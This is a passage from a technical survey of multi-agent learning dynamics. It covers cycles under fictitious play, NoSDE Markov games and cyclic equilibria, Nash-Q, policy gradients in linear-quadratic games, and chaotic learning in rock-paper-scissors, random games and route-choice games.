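| 3 | Scissors | Rock | Column | Row switches to paper |
| 4 | Paper | Rock | Row | Column switches to scissors |
| 5 | Paper | Scissors | Column | Row switches to rock |
| 6 | Rock | Scissors | Row | Column switches to paper |

The loser switches only when another action would have earned more in total against the opponent's whole history, so the switch is delayed. Whether the averages settle depends on how long these delays become.

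Matching pennies is the harmless case. After the row player switches to the winning side, its new action builds up a lead over the old one until the column player switches. The lead then shrinks at the same rate, so the row player switches again after about the same number of rounds. In practice, each player overshoots slightly and the stretches between switches lengthen, but so slowly that each new stretch is a smaller share of the history than the last. When Garrido-Merchán ran fictitious play on this game for 20,000 rounds, each player's share of heads was 0.5025, although both players were still switching.

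In Shapley's game, leads grow faster than they shrink. The row player switches from rock to scissors at the end of step 1, when rock's lead over scissors has run out. Scissors fell behind paper by one point per round during steps 4 and 5, and rock had caught up with paper by the end of step 5, so rock then led scissors by one point for each round of those two steps. In step 6, rock wins 2 per round while scissors would only tie, so the lead grows by 2 per round. In step 1, scissors would win 2 while rock earns 1, so the lead shrinks by only 1 per round. Step 1 must therefore last as long as steps 4 and 5 combined, plus twice the length of step 6.

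The same rule applies to every stay. If three stays in a row last one round each, the following ones last about 4, 10, 25, 64 and 163 rounds. Each is soon about 2.5 times as long as the one before, so the most recent stay always accounts for around 60% of all rounds played. The row player's overall share of scissors climbs to about 85%, drops to about 2% while the row player uses the other actions, and climbs again, so the average never becomes more stable as more rounds are played. Biggar and Papadimitriou identify this geometric lengthening as the reason fictitious play fails to converge to the equilibrium.

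Averaging can also fail with only two actions if there are three players. J. S. Jordan published an example in 1993. In one version, three players sit in a ring, each shows heads or tails, and each wins 1 by differing from the player on its left. They can't all win, since the side showing must change an even number of times around the ring. If all three show the same side, they all lose, and in each of the other six outcomes exactly one player loses. When that player switches, it wins, but the player on its right now matches it and becomes the loser. After six switches, the players are back at the outcome they started from.

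A player in the ring game builds up a lead during two stays and loses it at the same rate during the third. Each stay is therefore as long as the previous two together, as in the Fibonacci sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, and approaches 1.62 times the length of the one before. Each player's overall share of heads keeps swinging between roughly 19% and 81%, although the only equilibrium is for everyone to play heads with probability one half.

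These are the smallest games with a self-contained cycle of more than four steps, in a sense that Biggar and Papadimitriou make precise. They cite a proof that when one of two players has only two actions, fictitious play almost always reaches either an equilibrium in which each player sticks to one action or a four-step cycle, which averages out to an equilibrium. They also cite Krishna and Sjöström's result that in two-player games with an interior equilibrium, no repeating sequence longer than four steps averages out in this way.

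### Predicting cycles from the order of payoffs

Biggar and Papadimitriou use a game's preference graph to find out which cycles learners can fall into. Each joint action is a point in the graph. An arrow runs from one point to another if a single player can make that change without lowering their own payoff, and the arrow's weight is the amount that player gains. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the arrows lead from every other joint action towards mutual defection, and no arrow leaves it. In matching pennies, the arrows form the four-step loop.

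A sink equilibrium is a set of joint actions that can all be reached from one another by following arrows, with no arrow leaving the set. Mutual defection is a sink equilibrium with a single member. The six joint actions in the table above form another. From each of them, the only profitable change leads to the next step. The three ties have arrows leading into the cycle, but no arrows lead from the cycle back to them. The ring game has the same structure, with six outcomes in the cycle and two that lead into it.

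Biggar and Papadimitriou study two learning rules on this graph, the replicator dynamic and a continuous-time form of fictitious play called the best-response dynamic. They first ask whether a proposed repeating sequence of joint actions is stable, meaning that players who start anywhere in some region will follow it forever and approach the same rhythm. While play stays at one joint action, every action's score grows at a constant rate, so the scores at the end of that period are a fixed matrix times the scores at the beginning. Multiplying the matrices for all the periods gives one matrix for the whole cycle.

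The stability test uses the eigenvalues of this lap matrix, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches certain special directions. One eigenvalue must be a real number greater than 1 and larger in size than all the others. Scores that lie in its direction must also produce the proposed sequence, with every stay lasting a positive time. In the ring game, this eigenvalue is about 17.9, because a lap has six stays and each is 1.62 times as long as the one before. In matching pennies, no relevant eigenvalue exceeds 1. Each lap returns the scores to where they were, so there are infinitely many loops side by side and none of them attracts the others. The calculation takes polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the game and the length of the sequence.

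The same test works for the replicator dynamic, because a sequence is stable under it exactly when it is stable under the best-response dynamic. The two rules differ mainly when scores are close together, where the replicator dynamic spreads its probability across actions while the best-response dynamic still puts all of it on the leading action. On a stable cycle, the scores and the gaps between them grow with every lap, so the replicator dynamic eventually also puts nearly all its probability on the leading action most of the time.

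Eigenvalues aren't needed to show that some cycles are attractors. Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that whenever a sink equilibrium is a single cycle, it is an attractor of the replicator dynamic, so players who start close enough to it stay close and are drawn towards it. Part of the reason is that the best-response dynamic can switch only along arrows, so if no arrow leaves the cycle, the players can't leave it either. The harder part of the proof shows that, in cycles longer than four steps, the stays keep growing and all nearby paths approach the same rhythm. Four-step cycles need a separate argument because their stays don't grow.

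This theorem depends only on which outcomes each player prefers, not on how strong those preferences are. Errors in measuring the payoffs therefore matter only if they reverse a preference. An engineer who has estimated a small payoff table from simulations can use the graph as a quick warning that two common learning rules may never settle.

The test applies only to a proposed sequence, and nobody knows whether there is an efficient way to find a stable cycle or to show that none exists. Stable cycles can also occur outside sink equilibria, and some games produce more complicated motion, including chaos. The proofs assume that players learn continuously from exact payoffs, whereas deployed agents explore and learn from noisy samples. The graph is therefore better evidence that a cycle is possible than that a particular system will follow it.

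### Cycles that pay better than the equilibrium

The players in both of these games earn more by cycling than they would at the equilibrium. In the rock-paper-scissors variant, the cycle avoids ties, so the two players together earn 3 per round, compared with 2 at the equilibrium. In the ring game, two of the three players win at every step of the cycle, for a total of 2, while at the equilibrium each player wins half the time, for a total of 1.5.

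Ligett and Piliouras (2011) describe a result they proved with Robert Kleinberg and Éva Tardos for an uneven variant of matching pennies, which Biggar and Papadimitriou identify as Jordan's game. The game has a single Nash equilibrium, but natural learning rules approach a cycle with the highest total payoff the game allows. This payoff can be arbitrarily better than the equilibrium's, even when the numbers of players and actions are fixed.

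A small change to the ring game shows how this can happen. Suppose a player who shows tails next to heads on its left earns 10, while a player who shows heads next to tails still earns 1. At every step of the cycle, one player earns 10, one earns 1 and one earns nothing, for a total of 11, the most that any outcome gives. At the equilibrium, each player shows heads only one time in eleven, which makes its neighbour indifferent between heads and tails. The coins therefore usually match, and each player averages 10/11, for a total of about 2.7. Raising the prize from 10 to 99 increases the cycle's total to 100, but the equilibrium's total stays below 3.

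The total does not show how unevenly the players fare. At any given time, one player earns nothing, and each player's periods without earnings grow longer as the cycle continues.

Whether the cycle is better than the equilibrium can also depend on payoffs that have no effect on learning. Suppose that, in the original ring game, each player also loses 2 whenever the other two players' coins differ. No player can influence its own penalty, so the best responses, the equilibrium and the cycle stay the same. On the cycle, exactly two of the three pairs always differ, so the penalties add up to 4 and the total payoff drops from 2 to −2. At the equilibrium, each pair differs half the time, so the penalties average 3 and the total payoff is −1.5. The cycle is now worse than the equilibrium. Losses to customers or other outsiders could have the same effect without changing how the agents behave.

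Czechowski and Piliouras (2022), in *Poincaré-Bendixson Limit Sets in Multi-Agent Learning*, look for conditions under which cycling is safe in this sense. They study connected games in which every player has two actions and a payoff that depends on at most one other player. This includes the original ring game but not the version with charges. In these games, a broad class of continuous-time regularised learning rules can produce cycles but not chaos. When the players form a ring and the payoffs meet some further conditions, the average total payoff is at least that of the worst Nash equilibrium, whether or not the policies settle. The conditions still hold after small changes to the payoffs, so they can be checked on estimated payoff tables.

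## Cycles when games have states

When a game has states, an action affects both the current payoffs and what every player can earn later. Learners can then keep adapting to each other in a cycle, even if they never act at the same time and each can see exactly what the other has done.

### A two-state game with no deterministic equilibrium

*Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, 2005) gives an example with two players and two states. Player 1 acts in state 1 and player 2 acts in state 2. The player with the move can keep it, which leaves the game in the same state, or pass it to the other player, which changes the state. The discount factor is 3/4.

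| State and action | Next state | Player 1's reward | Player 2's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State 1, player 1 keeps** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **State 1, player 1 sends** | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| **State 2, player 2 keeps** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **State 2, player 2 sends** | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose first that both players use stationary policies, so each sends with the same probability every time it has the move. If player 2 always keeps, player 1 can send once and then collect 3 in every later round, for a return of 3/4 × 3 / (1 − 3/4) = 9. Keeping forever earns 1 / (1 − 3/4) = 4, so player 1 should send. If player 2 always sends, player 1 gets the move straight back and earns 0 by always sending. Keeping still earns 4, so player 1 should keep.

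Player 2, by contrast, does best by matching player 1. If both players always send, player 2 earns 0 and 3 in alternate rounds. Its return V satisfies V = 3/4 × (3 + 3/4 × V), which gives 36/7, or about 5.14. Always keeping earns only 4, so player 2 should send. If player 1 always keeps, player 2 earns nothing after sending, so it should keep and earn 4.

These four best responses form a loop. If both players send, player 1 gains by keeping. Player 2 then gains by keeping too, which makes player 1 want to send again, and then player 2 also gains by sending. No pair of deterministic stationary policies is therefore an equilibrium, just as no pair of definite choices is one in matching pennies.

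There is an equilibrium in which both players randomise. Let p and q be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 send. A player randomises only if both of its actions are worth the same. Keeping forever is worth 4 to player 1, so sending must be worth 4 as well. Since sending pays player 1 nothing immediately, state 2 must be worth 16/3 to it, because 3/4 × 16/3 = 4. In state 2, player 1's return is 3/4 × 4 = 3 if player 2 sends and 3 + 3/4 × 16/3 = 7 if player 2 keeps. Therefore

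3q + 7(1 − q) = 16/3, which gives q = 5/12.

By the same reasoning, state 1 must be worth 16/3 to player 2. There, player 2's return is 3 + 3/4 × 4 = 6 if player 1 sends and 3/4 × 16/3 = 4 if player 1 keeps. Therefore

6p + 4(1 − p) = 16/3, which gives p = 2/3.

No other stationary equilibrium exists. If either player stopped randomising, the other would have a single best response, and the loop would start again. Zinkevich and colleagues call games of this type NoSDE ("no stationary deterministic equilibrium") games and prove that each has exactly one stationary equilibrium.

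They find it surprising that such games need randomness at all. A player of matching pennies randomises to keep its choice hidden until the other has chosen. In these games, only one player moves at a time and both always know the state, so there is nothing to hide. The players need randomness only because a stationary policy cannot depend on the time or on past play.

### Why Q-values are not enough

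Value iteration, the repeated use of the Bellman operator, extends to several players. The algorithm keeps a table with every player's Q-value for every joint action in every state. In each state, it treats these Q-values as the payoffs of a one-round game, called the stage game. It selects an equilibrium of the stage game and uses each player's equilibrium payoff as that player's new value for the state. It then uses the new state values to compute the next table of Q-values.

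A stage game may have several equilibria, so the algorithm also needs an equilibrium-selection rule. The utilitarian rule, for example, picks the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff. In a correlated equilibrium, no player gains by disobeying its recommended action after seeing it, which is a stricter condition than that of a coarse correlated equilibrium. When only one player has a choice, the usual rules pick the action with the highest Q-value for that player.

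Researchers hoped that the final Q-values would reveal an equilibrium policy, as they do for one agent. In the two-state game they don't. At its stationary equilibrium, the Q-values are:

| Action | Player 1's Q-value | Player 2's Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 keeps in state 1** | 4 | 4 |
| **Player 1 sends in state 1** | 4 | 6 |
| **Player 2 keeps in state 2** | 7 | 4 |
| **Player 2 sends in state 2** | 3 | 4 |

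Player 1 gets 4 from either of its actions, so its own Q-values are consistent with any probability of sending. Only a probability of 2/3 makes player 2 indifferent, and the table doesn't determine that number. For example, if player 2's rewards when player 1 keeps and when player 2 sends both rise from 0 to 1/4, player 1 must send with probability 1/2 to make player 2 indifferent. The table of equilibrium Q-values does not change.

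Zinkevich and colleagues prove that every NoSDE game has a counterpart like this, with different rewards and a different equilibrium but identical Q-values. No procedure that uses only the Q-values can therefore find the equilibrium policy for both games. An algorithm that also stored state values might succeed, since state 1 is worth 16/3 to player 2 in the original game and 5 in the modified one. Zinkevich and colleagues mention this possibility but do not pursue it, and they knew of no existing algorithm that used both Q-values and state values.

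### From failed value iteration to a cyclic equilibrium

If we run value iteration on the original game with all values starting at zero, both players keep in the first iteration. State 2 is then worth 3 to player 1 and state 1 is worth 1, so sending (3/4 × 3 = 2.25) looks better than keeping (1 + 3/4 × 1 = 1.75). Player 1 switches to sending in the second iteration, and player 2 follows in the third. Player 1 goes back to keeping in the fourth, and player 2 does the same in the fifth. Both keep again in the sixth, and player 1 returns to sending in the seventh. The choices from iterations two to six then repeat in the same order forever.

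The contraction argument from the single-agent case fails because a player's action also affects the other player. At the equilibrium, player 1's Q-values for keeping and sending are both 4. If its Q-value for sending rises by 0.01, player 1 sends, and state 1 is worth 6 to player 2. If it falls by 0.01, player 1 keeps, and state 1 is worth 4 to player 2. A difference of 0.02 in player 1's Q-value therefore changes player 2's value by 2, whereas a contraction with a factor of 3/4 would allow a change of at most 0.015.

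*Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) points out that value iteration may not be a contraction even when all agents have the same reward, because different equilibria can have different values. In two-player zero-sum games, by contrast, every equilibrium has the same value.

Zinkevich and colleagues prove that under the utilitarian rule, value iteration never converges to the stationary equilibrium's values in any NoSDE game, wherever it starts. For the two-state game, with all values starting at zero, they prove the same for every equilibrium-selection rule. But they also show that the repeating choices have a useful interpretation. Each iteration adds a round to the beginning of a plan, so the choices form a schedule when the players follow them in reverse order:

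| Round | Player 1, if it has the move | Player 2, if it has the move | State after play settles | Rewards to players 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Sends | Keeps | 2 | 3, 1 |
| **2** | Keeps | Keeps | 2 | 3, 1 |
| **3** | Keeps | Keeps | 2 | 3, 1 |
| **4** | Keeps | Sends | 2 | 0, 0 |
| **5** | Sends | Sends | 1 | 0, 3 |

The schedule repeats after round 5. Play soon falls into this pattern wherever the game begins, and neither player can gain by departing from it. In round 4, for instance, player 2 gives up a reward of 1 by sending, but receives 3 when player 1 sends the move back in round 5. Player 1 is willing to send it back because player 2 will then keep for three rounds, each giving player 1 a reward of 3.

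Zinkevich and colleagues call such a schedule a cyclic equilibrium. It is a finite sequence of stationary policies that the players repeat, and no player can gain by deviating at any point. Unlike tit-for-tat, it does not react to what anyone has done. The players need a shared clock, which the paper describes as a referee who knows the current stage and tells each player what to do. An ordinary stationary equilibrium is a cyclic equilibrium with only one policy in the sequence.

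Both players do better here than at the stationary equilibrium, because they can use the clock to take turns instead of randomising. Over the five rounds, player 1 averages 1.8 per round and player 2 averages 1.2. At the stationary equilibrium, they randomise with probabilities 2/3 and 5/12, spend 5/13 of their time in state 1, and average about 1.21 and 1.13.

Some versions of value iteration settle in NoSDE games, but on policies that are not equilibria of either kind. Friend value iteration assumes the other player will do whatever helps, and Foe value iteration assumes the other player will do whatever hurts. In the two-state game, Friend makes both players send forever, which earns player 1 nothing, although it could get 4 by keeping. Foe makes both players keep forever, so player 1 gets 4 in state 1 when it could get 9 by sending.

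### How common the cycles are in random games

Zinkevich and colleagues ran value iteration on randomly generated games to find out whether the problem occurs only in special examples. Each reward was drawn uniformly from the whole numbers 0 to 99. Each joint action in a given state always led to the same next state, which was chosen at random when the game was generated. The discount factor was 3/4 in every game.

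They ran the algorithm for 1,000 iterations. They counted a run as having reached a stationary policy if no player's value for any state changed by more than 0.0001 in the last iteration, and a cycle of length k if each of the last k tables of state values matched the table k iterations earlier to the same accuracy. They looked for cycles of up to 100 iterations.

One set of tests used turn-taking games, in which player 1 acted in odd-numbered states and player 2 in even-numbered ones. The games had two to five states and two to ten actions per choice, with 1,000 games for each of the 36 combinations. Value iteration reached a stationary equilibrium in most of them. Of the failures, 48% were games with no deterministic stationary equilibrium, and in the rest the algorithm missed one that existed. When cycles also counted as success, value iteration succeeded in 99.99% of games.

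In the other set of games, both players chose simultaneously in every state. Value iteration became less likely to settle as the number of states increased, because a larger game has more places where part of the table can start cycling. In 26% of the games with ten states and three actions per player, none of the eight selection methods reached a stationary equilibrium. The utilitarian rule still reached a cyclic equilibrium about 99% of the time.

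The success rate for cycles is high partly because state values stay within fixed bounds. If the algorithm runs for long enough, two of its tables must therefore be almost the same. Suppose the final table differs by at most ε from the one k iterations earlier. The policies used in between then form a cycle from which no player can gain more than εγ / (1 − γ^k) by deviating. The experiments showed that the cycles were usually short enough to find within 1,000 iterations. Zinkevich and colleagues had no general bound on the length of the cycle or on the time needed to reach it. Their failure rates depend heavily on how they sampled the games, so these rates are not estimates for real systems.

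### What the example implies for independent learners

The theorems in this work are about value iteration with an equilibrium-selection rule, in which one program knows the game's rewards and transitions and calculates every player's values together. Researchers often cite the work as proof that independent Q-learners may never converge, but the theorems don't cover those learners, which each estimate only their own values from experience.

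Because the best responses form a loop, two independent Q-learners that keep exploring a little cannot settle on preferred actions in the two-state game. If their preferred actions stopped changing, each learner would face a fixed environment and its estimates would approach the correct values. One of them would then discover that its other action was better and switch. This argument does not rule out that the estimates themselves settle, since the values of keeping and sending could both approach 4 while the preferred action went on switching.

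### Learning equilibrium values from samples

Nash-Q is a sampled version of value iteration with equilibrium selection. Each agent observes everyone's actions and rewards and estimates every agent's Q-values for joint actions. After each step, the agent computes a Nash equilibrium of the estimated stage game in the new state and updates its estimates using the equilibrium payoffs. This can take a lot of computation. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) notes that computing a Nash equilibrium is intractable in general outside two-player zero-sum games.

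Junling Hu and Michael Wellman introduced the method in 1998 with a proof that it converges to a Nash equilibrium under stated conditions. The proof relied on a lemma that each update is a contraction. Bowling (2000), in *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in the lemma's proof and gave a counterexample to the lemma. He also gave stronger assumptions under which the lemma holds and examined how they narrow the range of games the result covers.

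The later guarantee in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Hu and Wellman, 2003) holds only if the stage games that arise during learning meet a condition. Roughly, either all of them must have an equilibrium that gives every agent its highest possible payoff, or all must have one at which no agent would be worse off if the others deviated. An engineer cannot easily check this in advance, because the payoffs in the stage games are the agents' estimates, which change as they learn.

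Hu and Wellman tested the method on two two-player grid games. The stage games in both broke the conditions. Learning still converged every time in the first game, which has only one equilibrium table of Q-values, but it sometimes failed to converge in the second, which has three. The conditions are therefore not necessary for convergence, and the failures occurred in the game where agents could be working towards different equilibria.

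In these tests, two Nash-Q agents were also more likely to reach a jointly optimal path than two independent Q-learners. Both agents performed better when at least one used Nash-Q than when neither did. These results come from two small games with offline learning, and Nash-Q had information that an independent learner lacks.

*Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (2014) reports a much larger experiment on repeated two-player matrix games, in which single-agent Q-learning outperformed many algorithms that were more complicated. These games had no changing states, so the result does not contradict Hu and Wellman's, but it does suggest that modelling the other players does not guarantee better performance.

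### Policy gradients in linear-quadratic games

Gradient learners face a similar problem in games where states and actions are continuous. Suppose a heater and a ventilation system control the same room. The state is a list of numbers, such as temperature and humidity, and each controller picks a number as its action. In a linear-quadratic game, the next state is a fixed linear function of the current state and everyone's actions:

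z(t + 1) = A z(t) + B₁u₁(t) + B₂u₂(t)

Here z is the state, u₁ and u₂ are the players' actions, and the matrices A, B₁ and B₂ describe the system. Each player's cost grows with the square of the state's distance from zero and the square of its own action, but the players may weigh these differently. The heater's cost might depend mostly on temperature and the ventilation system's mostly on humidity. A player's policy is a matrix K, and its action is −Kz. Each player adjusts its own K by gradient descent to reduce its total cost.

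With one player, this is a standard problem in control engineering, and gradient descent provably finds the best policy. Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) studied the case of several players in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*. They first proved that, under mild conditions on the starting states, the learners can settle only at a Nash equilibrium. If the other players' policies are held fixed, each player faces the single-player problem, in which a zero gradient means that its policy is optimal. So when all the gradients are zero, every player's policy is optimal given the others, which makes the joint policy a Nash equilibrium.

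The learners can stop only at an equilibrium, but they may never reach one, because an equilibrium can repel them. In a simpler case without states, player 1 chooses x to minimize x²/2 + 2xy, and player 2 chooses y to minimize y²/2 + 2xy. At x = y = 0, neither can reduce its cost alone, so this is an equilibrium. Suppose they start nearby, at x = 0.1 and y = −0.1. Player 1's gradient is x + 2y = −0.1, so it increases x to lower its cost. Player 2's gradient is y + 2x = 0.1, so it decreases y. Both move further from the equilibrium. They return to it only if they start with x exactly equal to y.

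Dynamical-systems theorists call such a point a saddle, because it attracts in some directions and repels in others. Saddles can be identified from the eigenvalues of the Jacobian of the cost gradients. Each gradient step of size h multiplies a small deviation along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − hλ, so the deviation shrinks if λ is positive and h is small enough, and grows if λ is negative. In the example with x and y, the eigenvalues are 3 and −1.

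Mazumdar and colleagues proved that if an equilibrium of a linear-quadratic game is a saddle, the nearby starting points from which policy gradient converges to it have zero volume, so learners with random starting policies fail to converge to it with probability 1, even if they start extremely close. Taking smaller steps does not change this, and the result also covers learners that use unbiased gradient estimates from samples and shrink their steps over time. In zero-sum linear-quadratic games, no equilibrium can be such a saddle, and learners that start close enough to an equilibrium always converge to it.

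### How often learners avoid the equilibrium

Mazumdar and colleagues then searched for games with saddle equilibria. Each game had two players and a state of two numbers, so each player had two numbers to learn. They fixed player 1's costs and its influence on the state, and varied three parameters for player 2: b, its influence on the first part of the state; q, the weight it gave to the second part; and r, the cost of its own action. For each setting of these parameters, they drew 1,000 versions of the matrix A, with entries uniform between 0 and 1. They computed an equilibrium of each game and checked the eigenvalues there.

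Depending on the setting, between 0% and 25% of the games had an equilibrium that policy gradient would almost surely avoid. The highest share, around 250 games in 1,000, occurred with b at 0, q at 0.01 and r near 0.35. With b at 0, the share was at least 5% for every tested value of q and r. The paper also reports finding no such games when b varied between −0.5 and 0.5 with q at 0.01 and r at 0.1. That range includes b = 0, so this result is hard to reconcile with the 5% minimum.

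These percentages are the share of equilibria that fail an eigenvalue test in one family of small games, not the share of games in which learners cycled. In a game with several equilibria, learners that avoid one could still settle at another. But if the only equilibrium is a saddle, learners that start from random policies near it have no other resting point to reach.

Mazumdar and colleagues ran policy gradient in two of the games, with a step size of 0.05 and starting policies within 0.25 of the equilibrium. In the first game, the eigenvalues at the equilibrium were 10.88, 2.02, −0.21 and −0.06. At this step size, a small deviation in the most unstable direction doubles about every 66 steps. In the second game, the unstable eigenvalues were a complex pair, which makes the learners spiral outwards.

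In both games, the players moved away from the equilibrium and approached a limit cycle. Within each game, different starting policies led to the same cycle. A test with three players also ended in a limit cycle. Unlike the loops in matching pennies with very small steps, these cycles attract nearby learners.

The running averages of the players' policies did not recover the equilibrium either. They approached a different point, and the players' average payoffs did not necessarily match the equilibrium payoffs. Mazumdar and colleagues suggest a possible reason but do not test it. In the zero-sum games where averaging works, the equilibrium neither attracts nor repels nearby learners, whereas a saddle repels them. For developers, the result means that averaging the policies from a training run is not a safe substitute for convergence in the games studied.

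## Chaos and abrupt changes in behaviour

Learners on a limit cycle never settle, but they are predictable because each lap resembles the one before. Other learners never repeat their path, and nobody can forecast it for long, even when their learning rule has no randomness. Even after learners have settled on a joint policy, a small change in one setting of the learning rule can remove that resting point and send them to a very different joint policy.

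### How chaos differs from cycling and from chance

Chaotic motion is bounded and determined by its starting point, but tiny initial differences grow exponentially. Chaotic learners that start twice from exactly the same joint policy follow the same path both times, unlike learners whose updates depend on chance. If the second start differs in the sixth decimal place, the two paths soon stop resembling each other. On a limit cycle, both runs would approach the same loop, with one staying slightly ahead of the other.

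The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average exponential rate at which close trajectories separate. A small difference d becomes about d × e^(λt) after t steps. Motion in several dimensions has several exponents, and the largest determines how fast forecasts fail. The largest exponent is typically negative when learners approach a fixed point, zero on a limit cycle and positive when the motion is chaotic.

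Suppose small errors grow exponentially at a rate λ of 0.1 per step, and a forecaster knows the current policies to within one millionth and can tolerate an error of 0.1. The error reaches that limit after growing by a factor of 100,000, which takes ln(100,000) / 0.1, or about 115 steps. Each time the initial measurement becomes a thousand times more precise, the forecast extends by only ln(1,000) / 0.1, or about 69 steps. These limits apply to the path of the policies, and the long-run averages of a chaotic system may still be easy to predict.

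### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, found chaotic learning dynamics in a slightly modified version of rock-paper-scissors. In their version, a tie gives one player a payoff of ε and the other −ε. The game is still zero-sum, and its only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with equal probability. Both players learn by the replicator dynamic, the small-step limit of multiplicative weights.

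In matching pennies, there are two probabilities, and the conserved quantity confines the players' strategies to simple loops. Rock-paper-scissors has four probabilities. The conserved quantity removes one dimension, and in the remaining three, paths can wind around one another without ever closing.

All the paths that Sato and colleagues simulated were regular when ε was zero. They report Lyapunov exponents for five starting points, which differ only in how one player divides half its probability between paper and scissors. Three of the five had a clearly positive exponent when ε was 0.25, and four did when ε was 0.5. The largest exponent was about 0.062 per unit of time, which would give the forecaster described above a horizon of about 187 units. The fifth starting point differed from the fourth by one percentage point, but its path was regular. Regular and chaotic paths are so finely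 interwoven in this game that nobody can tell in advance which type a given starting point will produce.

The recurrence theorem for zero-sum games still applies, so nearly every path keeps returning close to its start, though a chaotic path does so irregularly. The players' average payoffs equal those at the equilibrium, but Sato and colleagues point out that payoffs vary more from step to step than at the equilibrium, so a risk-averse player would be better off there.

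They also suggest why chaos might be common among capable learners. If an opponent's policy changes in a regular pattern, a player who can extrapolate will exploit it. Sufficiently sophisticated learners should therefore end up either at an equilibrium or in chaos, where there is no usable pattern. This is a conjecture, and their simulated players do not extrapolate.

### Random games with many actions

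*Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2011) tests whether such games are unusual by generating two-player games at random, with 50 actions for each player. Each game's payoffs are drawn from a normal distribution and stay fixed while the players learn. A parameter Γ sets the correlation between the two players' payoffs. The game is zero-sum when Γ is −1, and the payoffs are unrelated when Γ is 0.

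The players use a form of experience-weighted attraction, a rule that economists developed to describe how people learn in experiments. Each player keeps a score for every action. At each step, the player multiplies the old score by 1 − α and adds the action's expected payoff against the opponent's current policy. The player then chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(β × score). The parameter α sets how fast players forget, and β sets how strongly they favour actions with higher scores.

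When games were close to zero-sum and players forgot quickly, their policies usually converged. When payoffs were nearly unrelated and memories were long, they usually ended in limit cycles or chaos. In the most complicated cases, an action could have a probability as low as 10^−72 for a long time and then suddenly become one of the player's main choices. Payoffs also changed in bursts separated by calm periods. Galla and Farmer compare this to financial markets, where volatile days cluster together, but they do not fit their model to market data.

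Galla and Farmer also estimated the dimension of the chaos, which is roughly how many independent numbers it takes to describe the motion. If the dimension is low, an observer can look for a past moment that resembles the present one and see what happened next. If it is high, similar moments almost never recur, and the motion looks like noise. They conjecture that some games are therefore impossible to learn from past data with any algorithm. Their simulations cover only one family of learning rules, so the results can't establish a claim about every algorithm.

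### More players

*The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018) extends the model to any number of players, p. In the limit of small learning steps, the speed of forgetting, α, and the strength of choice, β, matter only through their ratio, α/β. If the players come to rest, each action's score settles at its payoff divided by α, so the action's probability is proportional to e^(payoff × β/α). The ratio α/β, which we can call the exploration rate, therefore measures how random the players' choices remain at rest.

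Sanders and colleagues calculated how high this rate must be for a unique resting point to be stable when each player has a very large number of actions. If the payoffs are uncorrelated, the threshold for p players is √(e(p − 1)), where e is about 2.718. This gives about 1.6 for two players, 3.3 for five and 16.4 for a hundred, in units of the typical spread in an action's average payoff when all other players choose evenly among their actions. The threshold grows with the square root of p − 1 because the other p − 1 players pass on independent disturbances, which partly cancel.

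The formula also holds approximately for large p when players' payoffs are negatively correlated, as they are among competitors. For any fixed exploration rate, enough competing players will therefore make the resting point unstable. In zero-sum games, two players settle with any amount of forgetting, but three or more can remain chaotic even if they forget a little. When payoffs are positively correlated, the learners still settle as players are added, but at one of several resting points, depending on their starting policies.

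The calculation shows where stability ends, but the evidence for chaos beyond that boundary comes from simulations. The simulations covered at most five players, because a game with ten players and ten actions each needs 100 billion payoffs. With five players and four actions each, the observed boundary was at a lower exploration rate than the formula predicts, so the formula overstated the instability. Sanders and colleagues classified a run as chaotic if it had neither settled nor begun to repeat after 500,000 steps, but some runs looked chaotic for a long time before suddenly settling.

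### Large steps in a traffic game

Chaos does not require random payoffs or opposed interests. Suppose many drivers choose between two routes every day, and each route's travel time increases linearly with its traffic. All drivers want to avoid congestion, and the game is a potential game. Let x be the share of drivers on route 1 and b the share at which both routes take the same time. If all drivers use multiplicative weights with the same fixed step size and the same starting policy, the odds of choosing route 1 change each day by a factor of e^(−a(x − b)), where a is the product of the step size, the total traffic and the combined slope of the two travel-time functions.

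Close to equilibrium, each day multiplies the deviation x − b by 1 − ab(1 − b). With b at 0.3 and a at 8, the factor is −0.68, so the drivers overshoot every day but by less each time. If the traffic doubles, a rises to 16 and the factor becomes −2.36, so each overshoot is larger than the last. The equilibrium is no longer stable, even though no driver has changed how they learn. A step size that was safe in a small trial can therefore be too large after release when the whole group reacts simultaneously to the same costs.

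When a is 20, drivers who start with 35% on route 1 approach a three-day cycle with shares of about 2.9%, 87.1% and almost zero. Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke proved that if a continuous rule for updating a single number has a three-step cycle, it also has uncountably many starting points whose paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close to one another and then move apart. This property, called Li–Yorke chaos, means that very complicated paths exist, but typical drivers may still follow a predictable one. In this example, drivers who start near the three-day cycle approach it, and small differences between their paths shrink by almost half every three days.

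Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, studied this game with drivers who start from different policies and learn at different speeds. They proved that if everyone learns slowly enough, the population converges to an equilibrium that depends on the starting policies. If the two routes have different cost functions and everyone learns fast enough, the system is Li–Yorke chaotic. Diversity among the drivers does not necessarily stabilise the system. In a simulation with 999 types of driver, whose learning speeds differed by a factor of up to seven, the system still behaved erratically after 20,000 rounds.

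The average share of drivers on route 1 nevertheless converges to b. In the three-day cycle, the shares average 30%, the same as at equilibrium. But total travel cost averages about 78% above its equilibrium level, because on the day when 87% of drivers choose route 1, most drivers sit in the worst congestion. An analyst who checks only average traffic would miss this increase. In the rock-paper-scissors game, by contrast, chaos left the average payoffs unchanged.

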